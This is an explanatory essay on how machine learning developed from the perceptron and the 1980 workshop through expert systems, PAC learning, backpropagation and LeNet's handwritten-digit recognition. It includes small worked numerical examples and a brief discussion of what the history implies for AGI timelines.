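# How machine learning went from little practical use to wide social effect in about forty years, and what that says about the speed of AGI

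## The forty-year claim and how to test it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by fitting them to data or experience instead of writing their rules by hand. Spam filters, speech recognition, product recommendations and chatbots all depend on it. In a 2015 review for *Science*, Jordan and Mitchell described the subject as building computers "that improve automatically through experience" and placed it at the intersection of computer science and statistics.

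In a common account of the field's history, machine learning had almost no practical use around 1980. It gradually became useful, mostly in narrow jobs that the public never saw, and began to affect whole societies only in the last decade or so. People also use this history to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. They argue that if machine learning needed forty years to matter, AGI probably won't appear suddenly either.

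Writing from the time supports the early part of the claim. An encyclopedia article, *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), reported substantial progress on learning programs, but only "in highly restricted environments". Langley's 1986 editorial *On Machine Learning*, which opened the journal *Machine Learning*, said the journal would emphasise basic research and also consider applications. By 2015, Jordan and Mitchell could cite uses of learning methods in health care, manufacturing, education, finance, policing and marketing. A 2018 essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, *The Roles of Machine Learning in Biomedical Science*, described a move from "a niche discipline to a major driver of economic activity" within a couple of decades. These are impressions, not measurements, and people inside a field tend to exaggerate its success, which makes the modest early descriptions more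 believable than the later ones.

In a February 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) summed up how today's AI came about by saying that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training them was easier and worked much better. That is when training overtook hand-writing as the main way to build AI, but the same lecture describes growing commercial use of machine learning well before 2012. On some tasks, training also outperformed hand-writing much earlier. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell recalls a doctoral student of the 1980s, Dean Pomerleau, whose trained program steered a vehicle far better than the hand-written ones of the day.

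### Fitting a rule instead of writing one

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) has an example small enough to do on paper, which is predicting the sex of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Someone writing the program by hand would ask a marine biologist for a rule and type it in. Engineers built expert systems this way, interviewing specialists and writing down rules for the programs to reason with. Such systems had an impact in industry, but they adapted poorly to new information, and the interviewing never ended. In *Machine Learning*, Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983) called the problem a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" and gave it as the reason many researchers had recently turned to machine learning.

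The learning approach starts from labelled cases, which are examples that come with the right answer. In an invented example, a biologist has sexed eight snails. The four males have 5, 6, 8 and 11 rings, and the four females have 9, 10, 10 and 12. The rule is "female if the snail has at least *t* rings", and only the number *t* can be adjusted. Training means searching for the value of *t* that makes the fewest mistakes on these eight cases. Setting *t* to 8 misplaces two males. Setting it to 10 misplaces a male and a female. Setting it to 9 misplaces only the male with 11 rings, so the program keeps 9. The search determined that number, but people chose what to count, the form of the rule, and the labels.

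The score of seven out of eight overstates the rule's accuracy, because the threshold was chosen using the same snails. A program that memorised the eight cases would score eight out of eight but could not classify a snail with 7 rings. For this reason researchers keep some labelled cases, called the test set, out of training and use them afterwards to estimate how well the program does on new ones. If the test set consists of males with 7 and 10 rings and females with 9 and 13, the threshold rule gets three of the four right and the memorising program gets one. Hardt and Recht, working from counts for a whole population of abalone, arrive at the same cut between 8 and 9 rings, but add that it still makes many mistakes because the number of rings is only weakly related to sex.

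A neural network is a learned function made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. It may have billions of weights, while the snail rule has only *t*, but for both, we adjust the numbers using the training cases and then judge the result on new cases.

*Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), a 1996 lecture reissued with new notes, describes a program that learned to diagnose abdominal pain from the records of 6,387 Scottish patients. Each record showed which of 135 symptoms the patient had and which of nine diagnoses they received. For each disease, the program used a statistical test to find the symptom most strongly associated with it, divided the patients into those with and without that symptom, and repeated the step within each group. It then calculated what share of the patients with a given combination of symptoms had the disease. On new patients, this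 method gave the right diagnosis 65% of the time. A simpler method, which treats symptoms as independent of one another among patients with the same disease, reached 74%. Junior doctors scored 61%, registrars (doctors in specialist training) 65% and consultants 76%.

Machine learning researchers in 1980 would have been less likely to run that comparison. Tom Dietterich, then a student in the field, recalls in Mitchell's lecture that they had no settled idea of a separate test set. Statisticians and pattern-recognition researchers had long split their data in two. According to Hardt and Recht, researchers in the late 1980s began to reuse the same split as a benchmark, a shared dataset and score for comparing rival methods. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces the word to computer hardware, where buyers used benchmarks to choose between machines. The US defence research agency DARPA then paid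 for a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems, and David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could now see a small improvement within days and build on it. Beating the best earlier score has since become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), borrowing from Hardt, calls the "iron rule" of the field.

Results from before the late 1980s are hard to compare with later ones, which makes progress hard to date. Even a good test score applies only to new cases from the same source as the training cases. The 74% on Scottish patients does not guarantee the same result at a hospital that has different patients or keeps records differently.

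### Demonstration, routine use, societal consequence

A good score and a changed society can lie decades apart, so it helps to date them separately.

A *demonstration* is the first time a learning system does a real task convincingly in front of other researchers. Its date can come from published test results, a contest win, or a machine that people watched at work. Gammerman's comparison with the doctors qualifies as a demonstration, but it isn't evidence that any hospital came to rely on the program.

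*Routine use* begins when an organisation depends on the system in its daily work. The best evidence is how many cheques or messages the system handles in a day, what the operator has said about it on record, and what staff have to do when it breaks down. Even a successful pilot does not count. Lists of successful applications need care because they can include systems that were not in routine use. In 1996 Gammerman named programs that screened credit card applications, counted small volcanoes in images of Venus, and predicted earthquakes. A bank might well have depended on its screening program every working day, whereas the Venus program was a research tool.

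*Societal consequence* means that the system changes outcomes for a large part of the public. User counts are the easiest evidence to find, but they are rather weak because people can adopt a product that changes little in their lives. Measured changes in prices, wages, health, accidents or the information people see are stronger evidence, though they usually give a range of years instead of a date. People also tend to date this stage too late, because a program that scores loan applications or ranks search results can affect millions who have never heard of it, while a chatbot gets press coverage in its first week.

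The three stages make the common account testable. The account would be wrong if organisations already depended on learning systems on a large scale in 1980. It would also be wrong if such systems had changed outcomes for much of the public well before the 2010s, and it looks more vulnerable on this point.

### Where to start the clock

Gammerman's lecture lists several possible starting points for machine learning: Claude Shannon's 1949 proposal for a chess program that learns, Ronald Fisher's statistical methods of the 1930s for separating two groups, David Hume on induction, William of Ockham, and Aristotle. The list is partly a joke, but Fisher's place on it raises a real difficulty, because if machine learning means fitting rules to data, much of it is older than the computer. Hardt and Recht open their history in 1693, when the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths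 from Breslau to work out what a life annuity should cost at each age. Life insurance grew into a major industry on predictions of that kind. So "almost no practical use around 1980" must be a claim about computer programs that learn, and more narrowly about the work of people who saw themselves as building them, since it cannot be true of statistical prediction in general.

Even with that restriction, there is a case for at least three starting dates. The table gives the number of years from each to 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and to 2022, Mitchell's approximate date for the release of large language models.

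| Start | Event | Years to 2012 | Years to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Public announcement of the perceptron, an early neural network | 54 | 64 |
| 1980 | First machine learning workshop | 32 | 42 |
| 1986 | Backpropagation, a way to train networks of several layers, becomes widely known | 26 | 36 |

The case for starting in 1958 is that Hardt and Recht judge the decade after the perceptron to have had essentially all the ingredients of modern supervised learning, which is learning from labelled cases. But artificial intelligence researchers then turned to logic and hand-coded knowledge, and work on fitting rules to data went on largely outside their field. The time since 1958 therefore reflects neglect as well as difficulty, and counting from that date makes machine learning look slower than counting from a later one.

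Counting from 1986 traces the technique behind today's language models, which descend from the multi-layer networks that backpropagation made trainable. But choosing that date relies on knowing which technique would succeed. Mitchell recalls that by 2012 neural networks had become scarce in machine learning because newer statistical methods had displaced them. Much of the practical use before then also came from other methods. Decision trees, which sort a case by asking a series of questions about it, were in Mitchell's estimate probably among the most commercially used methods by 2010. A history that begins in 1986 leaves out their origin, since Ross Quinlan had already presented a program for learning them at the 1980 workshop.

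Research on learning programs became a recognisable field around 1980. Mostow (1983), in *Report on Machine Learning Workshop*, says the first workshop met at Carnegie Mellon in the summer of 1980. Langley's editorial and Mitchell's lecture give the same year, while Hardt and Recht give 1981. A book of selected papers followed in 1983, which Norvig, in *Review of Machine Learning*, called the first published collection on the subject. From then on, there is a continuous record of what researchers could do and what they thought it was good for, which is needed to study the field's pace.

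The choice has a drawback, because the field of 1980 differed from today's in kind as well as size. Hardt and Recht remark that its early papers read as if they came from a different discipline, with much logic and little statistics. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, recalled that in 1986 most researchers in the community counted only certain methods as part of their field, chiefly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later the field also included neural networks, probabilistic methods and applied work. Some of the apparent progress between 1980 and 2000 is therefore a change in what people called machine learning.

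About 1980 remains the most defensible starting date, but it is a convention, so any conclusion about AGI drawn from it should also be checked by counting from 1958 and from 1986. A conclusion that holds from 1980 but fails from either of the other years depends on the choice of starting date.

### From the record to AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, talks about the first system that can in principle do anything a person can do. Epoch AI's podcast episode *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* gives dates for milestones such as sustained economic growth of 5% a year or more. A system could meet Garfinkel's description years before an economy grew that fast, and the faster growth might come from systems that don't meet it. A system that can do "nearly any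 intellectual task a person can do" will serve as a working definition, provided that each forecast is also presented with its own definition.

That leaves the questions of what caused the acceleration after about 2012 and what the pace implies about AGI. Jordan and Mitchell credit new algorithms and theory, abundant online data and cheap computation, and Hardt and Recht would add benchmarks and shared code, but these lists don't establish how much each factor contributed. Garfinkel thinks AGI could well emerge gradually, through many useful systems of growing breadth. What the pace implies about AGI depends on why machine learning took so long. The forty-year average is a poor guide to the next ten years if the obstacles were weak computers and scarce data. But if machine learning was slow because hospitals, banks and governments take decades to absorb any new tool, the delay could well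 recur, though it would affect the use of AGI rather than its invention.

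## Learning programs around 1980

Someone building a learning program in 1980 would probably not have considered a neural network. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), the historian Thomas Haigh notes that Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and that the most widely used textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned them. Yet around 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known neural network, had been as prominent as the people now remembered as the founders of AI, as Haigh writes in a later column, *Between the Booms* (2024).

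### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I Perceptron, viewed an image through a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that fixed wiring connected the sensors to 512 intermediate units, and adjustable weights connected those to eight output units. Each output unit multiplied each incoming signal by its weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After each mistake, a simple rule shifted the weights towards the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could sort the training images perfectly, this rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

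For some tasks no such setting exists. One of them is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a single unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* could compute it. Four things would have to be true:

- With both inputs 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so *a* > *t*.
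- With only the second input on, it must fire, so *b* > *t*.
- With both inputs on, it must stay off, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values that meet all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It takes each input with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit also takes each input with weight 1, but it takes the extra unit with weight −2 and has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's total is 1 and it fires. With both on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off.

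Researchers already knew this in 1961, as Olazaran shows from a review published that year. They could choose such weights by hand for a tiny example, but until backpropagation they had no reliable rule for learning them when more than one layer was adjustable. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival project at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group tried repeatedly to find one and never succeeded.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT extended the exclusive-or result to whole images. One task was parity, deciding whether the number of active sensors is odd or even. They proved that a perceptron with one adjustable layer can do this only if at least one intermediate unit receives a signal from every sensor. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small local observations. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't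 see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He also objected that the book concentrated on the simplest kind of perceptron. The second objection was stronger, because Minsky and Papert had no theorem against networks with more layers, only an intuitive judgement.

Mitchell credits the book with stopping work on perceptrons, but Olazaran's interviews suggest the decline began earlier. By the mid-1960s a group at the Stanford Research Institute was running out of money and ideas, and switched to a robot controlled by hand-written symbolic programs. Widrow's group moved into antennas and signal processing. Rosenblatt continued, but DARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Many researchers then took a result about the limits of one-layer machines to apply to neural networks in general. Neglect only partly explains the long delay that followed, because several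 capable groups had already tried and failed to train deeper networks.

### Thirty people and thirty talks

Winston's doctoral thesis, published a year after *Perceptrons*, described a program that learned in another way. It processed line drawings of arches and of things that were not arches, one at a time, and built up a description such as "two blocks that do not touch and together support a roof". During the 1970s most AI researchers interested in learning worked on symbolic descriptions of this kind.

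About thirty researchers came to the first machine learning workshop in 1980. In a 2026 interview with Mitchell, Tom Dietterich remembers thirty completely different talks. He says the psychologist John Anderson talked about models of human thinking, and Mitchell presented a program that learned to solve integrals. Dietterich had compared several learning algorithms by working through them by hand and counting the computationally intensive matching steps each one needed. He describes this as something like the first attempt to compare learning algorithms designed for the same task.

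The participants believed that each learning problem had one right answer. They came from a tradition that represented knowledge in logic, so they expected a program to recover a particular logical expression. Dietterich recalls running the algorithms of his supervisor, Ryszard Michalski, and getting a different expression that fitted the training cases as well as the expected one. They counted that as a failure. Researchers had to know the answer beforehand to judge a program this way, and according to Dietterich, this forced almost everyone outside the Stanford group to work on toy problems. This standard also made a separate test set seem unnecessary.

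Mitchell's thesis described a method called version spaces, which kept a list of every rule consistent with the examples so far and deleted rules that new examples contradicted. When one rule remained, the program could detect that learning was complete. Before then, it could select the example that would shrink the list fastest and have a teacher label it. The remaining rule was guaranteed to be correct only if the list had included the correct rule at the start and every label was right, but the labels in real data are seldom all right.

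Dietterich is describing events from 46 years ago, and he later became a leading advocate of statistical testing, so he may remember the early field as more naive than it was. But Mitchell, who helped organise the workshop, agrees that the field was chaotic. Neither of them realised how close the statisticians were. While Dietterich was a doctoral student at Stanford, he never met Trevor Hastie or Rob Tibshirani, who were students in a department about a hundred metres away and later became prominent in statistical learning.

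### Two programs that worked

Bruce Buchanan's group at Stanford built Meta-DENDRAL to help with a task chemists cared about, working out a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. A chemist who knows how a type of molecule tends to break can infer its structure from those masses. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, made these inferences using rules that people had supplied, while Meta-DENDRAL learned such rules from molecules whose structures chemists already knew.

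Each rule's condition described a small arrangement of atoms and bonds, and its conclusion named the bonds likely to break wherever that arrangement occurred. To test a rule, a program had to search for the arrangement inside each molecule and check the predicted fragments against the measured spectrum. A good rule applied to many molecules and predicted fragments that really appeared. Searching for one arrangement of connected points inside another takes a lot of computation, and Dietterich was counting this same step by hand.

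The group had fewer than a dozen spectra for the ketoandrostanes, a small class of steroids. Buchanan says in Mitchell's lecture that the program found rules predicting how a new member of the class would fragment, and that a refereed chemistry journal published them. To his knowledge, no symbolic learning program had produced a published scientific result before. Each spectrum contains many peaks, so the program had more data than the number of spectra suggests, but peaks from the same molecule are not independent evidence. Publication shows that chemists found the rules worth reading, but is little evidence of how well the method would work on other classes of molecule.

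Ross Quinlan's program ID3 began as a response to a classroom challenge. Quinlan was visiting Stanford when Donald Michie asked the students in his course on learning to predict the outcome of a chess endgame with king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan remembered decision trees from his doctoral supervisor, the psychologist Earl Hunt, and wrote a program to build them.

ID3 starts with all the positions and selects the question that best separates the outcomes. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share *p* of the positions are lost and the rest are safe, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*), which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when every position has the same outcome. Suppose there are eight positions, four lost and four safe, so the entropy is 1. Question A divides them into two groups of four, one with three losses and the other with one. Each group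 has an entropy of 0.81, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.19. Question B separates two lost positions from the other six, of which two are lost. The entropies of these groups are 0 and 0.92, and the average, weighted by group size, is 0.69. Question B reduces the entropy by 0.31, so ID3 uses it first. It then repeats the process on the remaining six positions until every group has a single outcome.

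Quinlan recalls reaching about 95% on the endgame and 100% the following year. He started with a table that already listed the endgame positions with their outcomes, and he aimed to reproduce it exactly with a much smaller tree. His figures therefore can't be compared with a diagnosis program's score on new patients. For the same reason, Dietterich calls ID3 lossless compression and says it was not yet inductive learning.

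Quinlan's program changed how researchers worked. Most programs of the time revised a rule after each new example, and Mitchell says he had not thought of looking at all the data at once, as Quinlan's program did. Quinlan described each chess position with a simple list of features. Many of his colleagues thought that learning needed descriptions that included relations between parts, like Winston's of arches. Quinlan put the relevant relations into the features by hand, which made the program's problem much easier. Later decision-tree programs could use the same kind of list to describe a loan applicant or a patient.

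### Why the money went to expert systems

At Stanford, Dietterich found it rather lonely to work on learning. Edward Feigenbaum, who headed the project there, thought the real task was to get knowledge from human experts into the computer. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, ran the resulting rules on test cases, traced each mistake back through the rules that produced it, and asked the expert for a correction. Feigenbaum argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

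This was a sensible choice in 1980, because expert systems needed no large collection of labelled cases. They soon succeeded commercially. XCON, which John McDermott designed at Carnegie Mellon and which had 480 rules in its first release, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into manufacturing configurations. Haigh reports that the company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments also provided money, partly because Feigenbaum and others warned that Japan's Fifth Generation computing project would overtake the United States. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

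*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts typical estimates of commercial investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985. An industry insider recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert systems business never became very large. Both can be right, because companies spent much of the money on their own AI departments. Companies in the 1980s were willing to try AI when they thought it would be profitable, so the lack of learning programs in business at that time had more to do with the programs' limited abilities than with slow adoption by institutions.

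By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies found that they had to hire a new kind of scarce expert to use software meant to replace scarce experts. Senator adds that the systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge and often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnoses illness saves a doctor little time if the doctor spends little time on diagnosis. DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale had described a similar collapse, which some people were already calling an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

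Historians disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Senator dates one from the mid-1970s to 1980. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. Slides from a lecture by Haigh show membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's main AI group rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Some large laboratories could still have lost funding while the field grew. But since membership nearly tripled, a general collapse of AI is a poor explanation for how little learning programs could do in 1980.

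After the later collapse, combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and grants became harder to get. Machine learning suffered less than this suggests. The failure of hand-written rules gave researchers a strong reason to find ways for programs to learn rules instead. Senator notes that the main American AI conference already grouped machine learning with knowledge acquisition in 1987. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old approaches also made room for new ones, including methods based on probability.

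### How many examples are enough

Three years before that conference, Leslie Valiant had published a theory in which learning succeeds if the program will probably produce an approximately correct rule, even if it isn't exactly right. The theory assumes that training examples come at random from some source and that new cases come from the same source. Two numbers make the definition of success exact. The first, ε, is the error rate we will accept on new cases, and the second, δ, is the chance we will accept that unrepresentative training examples lead to a rule with a higher error rate than ε.

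In the standard textbook case, the program chooses from a finite set *H* of possible rules and picks one that fits all *m* training examples. Consider a bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than a share ε of new cases. Its chance of getting one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all *m* right is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, where |*H*| is the number of rules in the set. The chance that any of them survives training is therefore at most |*H*|*e*^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives

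*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

If twenty yes-or-no choices define a rule, |*H*| is 2^20, or about a million. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/ε is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, or 337.2, so 338 examples are enough to be 95% sure of a rule that is at least 95% accurate. Forty choices give about a trillion rules but raise the requirement only to 615 examples. Cutting the error rate to 1% with the original million rules raises it much more, to 1,686, and the number grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

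Allowing approximate answers mattered because two rules may differ only on a case that comes up once in a million examples, and a program that has to find the exactly right rule may need millions of them to tell the two apart. Valiant's learner can ignore the difference because it will hardly ever matter. A program therefore no longer had to count as a failure if it found a different expression from the expected one. Dietterich now dates statistical machine learning from Valiant's paper, though he was puzzled at first by the talk Valiant gave at a later workshop.

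Mitchell calls it the first practical theory of how many examples a learner needs. But Hardt and Recht point out that pattern-recognition researchers had already proved a related result in the 1960s. They showed that a perceptron that fitted its training data would also do well on new cases from the same source. AI researchers were partly recovering knowledge their field had left behind. The formula also doesn't predict how long a computer will take to find a rule that fits.

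### Was it useless?

Meta-DENDRAL's published rules show that learning programs were of some use around 1980. The rules were a narrow contribution to chemistry, and their publication isn't evidence that laboratories depended on the program in their daily work.

Credit scoring is a more serious counterexample. American lenders had been using statistical scorecards since the late 1950s. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as years in the same job, adds them up, and compares the total with a cut-off. A perceptron's output unit does the same calculation. Statisticians set the points by fitting them to records of which earlier borrowers had repaid. By the late 1970s scorecards affected who could borrow, and they were common enough that US lending regulations defined what counted as a statistically sound scoring system. But the people who built them called the work statistics and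 had little contact with AI.

Echo cancellers in the telephone network used a learning rule that came directly from neural network research. In 1959 Widrow and a student, Marcian Hoff, devised the rule to adjust the weights of a single artificial neuron. After failing to train deeper networks, Widrow's group used it in adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to a changing signal. In an echo canceller, the filter predicts the echo on a line as a weighted sum of recent values of the outgoing signal and subtracts the prediction. The remaining echo is the error, and the rule changes each weight slightly, in proportion to the error times the signal value that the weight multiplies. Engineers could not fix the weights in advance because every telephone line is different.

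A team at Bell Laboratories began applying such filters to telephone systems in the second half of the 1960s. Widrow told Olazaran that the filters let modems send four times as much data through the same channel without losing reliability, and that by about 1990 even the cheapest modems contained one. Hardly anyone who used those modems would have known that the filter was an artificial neuron that learned.

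The claim that machine learning had almost no practical use around 1980 is therefore roughly true of the work done by the people who met at Carnegie Mellon. But engineers were using a trained artificial neuron on telephone lines within about ten years of the perceptron's announcement in 1958. Learning systems took much longer to handle harder tasks, such as recognising images and speech.

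## Neural networks that read handwriting and bank cheques, 1986 to 1998

Widrow's group had looked for a rule that could train a network with more than one adjustable layer. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made such a rule, backpropagation, widely known. David Parker and Yann LeCun had already worked out versions of it independently. According to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), the basic idea had appeared in the control theory literature of the early 1960s, but hardly anyone then saw its use for machine learning. At least part of the delay after the perceptron therefore happened because researchers overlooked an existing idea.

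### Backpropagation with four weights

A perceptron's output unit is either on or off. A small change to one of its weights usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues used units with a smooth output instead. A unit with a weighted total of *x* outputs σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. Any small change to a weight then changes the final output slightly, and calculus gives the rate of change.

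An example network has one input, two hidden units A and B (units between the input and the output), and one output unit. The weights from the input are 0.5 to A and −0.5 to B. The weights to the output unit are 1 from A and −1 from B. In this training case, the input is 1 and the right answer is 1.

The forward pass calculates the output. A gives σ(0.5) = 0.6225 and B gives σ(−0.5) = 0.3775, so the output unit's total is 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245, and its output is σ(0.245) = 0.561. The usual measure of error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, here ½(0.561 − 1)² = 0.0964.

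The backward pass works out how the error would respond to each weight. The weight from the input to A affects the error through a chain of five steps:

- The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.561 − 1 = −0.439.
- The output changes with the output unit's total at a rate of 0.561 × (1 − 0.561) = 0.246.
- That total changes with A's output at a rate of 1, the weight between them.
- A's output changes with A's own total at a rate of 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.235.
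- A's total changes with the weight at a rate of 1, the value of the input.

The overall rate is the product of the five rates, by the chain rule of calculus, or −0.0254. Because it is negative, raising this weight slightly would lower the error. The update moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to that weight's rate. With a step size of 1, the four weights change as follows.

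| Weight | Before | Rate of change of error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −0.0254 | 0.5254 |
| Input to B | −0.5 | 0.0254 | −0.5254 |
| A to output | 1 | −0.0673 | 1.0673 |
| B to output | −1 | −0.0408 | −0.9592 |

A second forward pass gives an output of 0.578 and an error of 0.0891. One update reduces the error only slightly, so training repeats the procedure many times over all the cases.

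The first two rates in the chain are the same for all four weights. Backpropagation calculates them once and passes the result back through the layers, so a single backward pass covers the whole network. Changing each weight separately and rerunning the network to measure the effect would take 10,000 extra runs per update for a network with 10,000 weights.

The method only makes small changes that reduce the error, so it can stop at a setting that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm and saw the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, but they had no proof that it would stay rare.

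### Two families and a missing word

One of their tests used two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and the other of twelve Italians. Each fact about a family consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, the network had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts. The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it then completed the other four correctly.

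Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was related to whom. These units fed into a layer of only six hidden units, so the network had to learn to describe each of the 24 people with six numbers. After training, one of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had supplied these features, which also explain the network's success on new facts. Hinton argued in *Learning distributed representations of concepts* that a program which only recorded which inputs had occurred with which outputs would do badly on the held-out cases.

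If each fact is read as a three-word sentence, the network predicts the last word from the first two. Today's language models also turn each word into a list of learned numbers and use those numbers to predict what comes next, so this network is an early ancestor of them. The network was tiny, and four test cases prove little, because a network that got new facts right only half the time would still get all four right one time in sixteen.

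### Postcodes from Buffalo

LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and then joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A group there was already working on handwritten US postcodes. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) described a system that combined neural networks with older techniques and used hand-chosen weights in its first few layers. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained every layer by backpropagation in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*.

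Their data came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already located the postcodes and separated the digits, itself a hard task. That left 9,298 images of 16 by 16 pixels, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

In LeCun's design, each hidden unit in the first layer was connected to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, whereas an ordinary network would connect it to all 256 pixels in the image. A group of 64 units covered the image with overlapping patches, and all 64 used the same 25 weights, a technique called weight sharing. A feature such as the end of a stroke looks much the same wherever it appears, so weights that detected it in one place detected it everywhere. An ordinary network, with a separate weight for each connection, would have to learn to detect it separately in each position. Mathematicians call applying one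 small set of weights across an image a convolution, so networks of this kind are called convolutional networks.

The first layer had twelve such groups, each with its own 25 weights. It had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 adjustable numbers, made up of the 300 shared weights and a separate threshold for each unit. The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 adjustable numbers. Having fewer numbers to fit reduces the danger that a network memorises its training cases. The only change to training is that backpropagation, after calculating a rate for every connection as usual, adds up the rates of the connections that share a weight.

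Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, whose processor ran at under 17 megahertz. The network then misread 10 of the training digits and 102 (5.0%) of the test digits. For practical use, LeCun and colleagues thought it mattered more how many doubtful digits the system would have to pass to a person to get the error on the rest down to 1%. That was 12.1%, but they chose the cut-off for rejection using the test digits themselves, so the figure is probably somewhat too low. A network without weight sharing, with about the same number of adjustable numbers, had an error rate of 8.1% and had to reject 19.4%.

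A second 1989 paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues), reported an error of 3.4% with only 2,578 adjustable numbers. Most of that apparent improvement came from adding 700 printed digits to the test set, all of which the network read correctly. On the handwritten digits alone, the error was about 4.6%.

The special design may also have mattered less than its inventors thought. Martin and Pittman, working in Austin, got error rates of 4% to 5% on digits scanned from bank cheques. They found that the arrangement of connections made surprisingly little difference if the training set was large. Later results on cleaner data supported LeCun's view that the design mattered, but simply straightening slanted digits before training gave an ordinary network much of the same benefit.

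### More digits and a bigger network

The Bell Laboratories group soon found that they were "starved for training data", according to *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues. Their test set was also too small. A method with a 3% error rate made only about 60 mistakes on it, so a few lucky guesses could change the ranking of two methods.

The US standards institute NIST then released a much larger collection and held a competition. Many entrants had error rates below 1% on digits they had held back from the training data, but did much worse on the official test. Census workers had written the training digits, while uncooperative high-school students had written the test digits. The group at Bell Laboratories mixed the two sources and split them into new training and test sets, keeping each writer's digits in only one set where it could identify the writers.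 The new dataset, MNIST, had 60,000 training digits and a test set of which the group used 10,000. It became one of the most widely used benchmarks in machine learning.

By 1998 their main network was LeNet-5, which had 60,000 adjustable numbers and an error of 0.95% on MNIST. Adding artificially distorted copies of the training digits reduced this to 0.8%. The fall from 5% in 1989 exaggerates the progress in network design, because about 2% of the characters in the postcode test set were cut out so badly that they were unreadable or seemed mislabelled. A better comparison is LeNet-1, which had the same design as the smaller network of 1989 and an error of 1.7% when trained on MNIST. More and cleaner data therefore account for most of the improvement, and the larger network for most of the rest.

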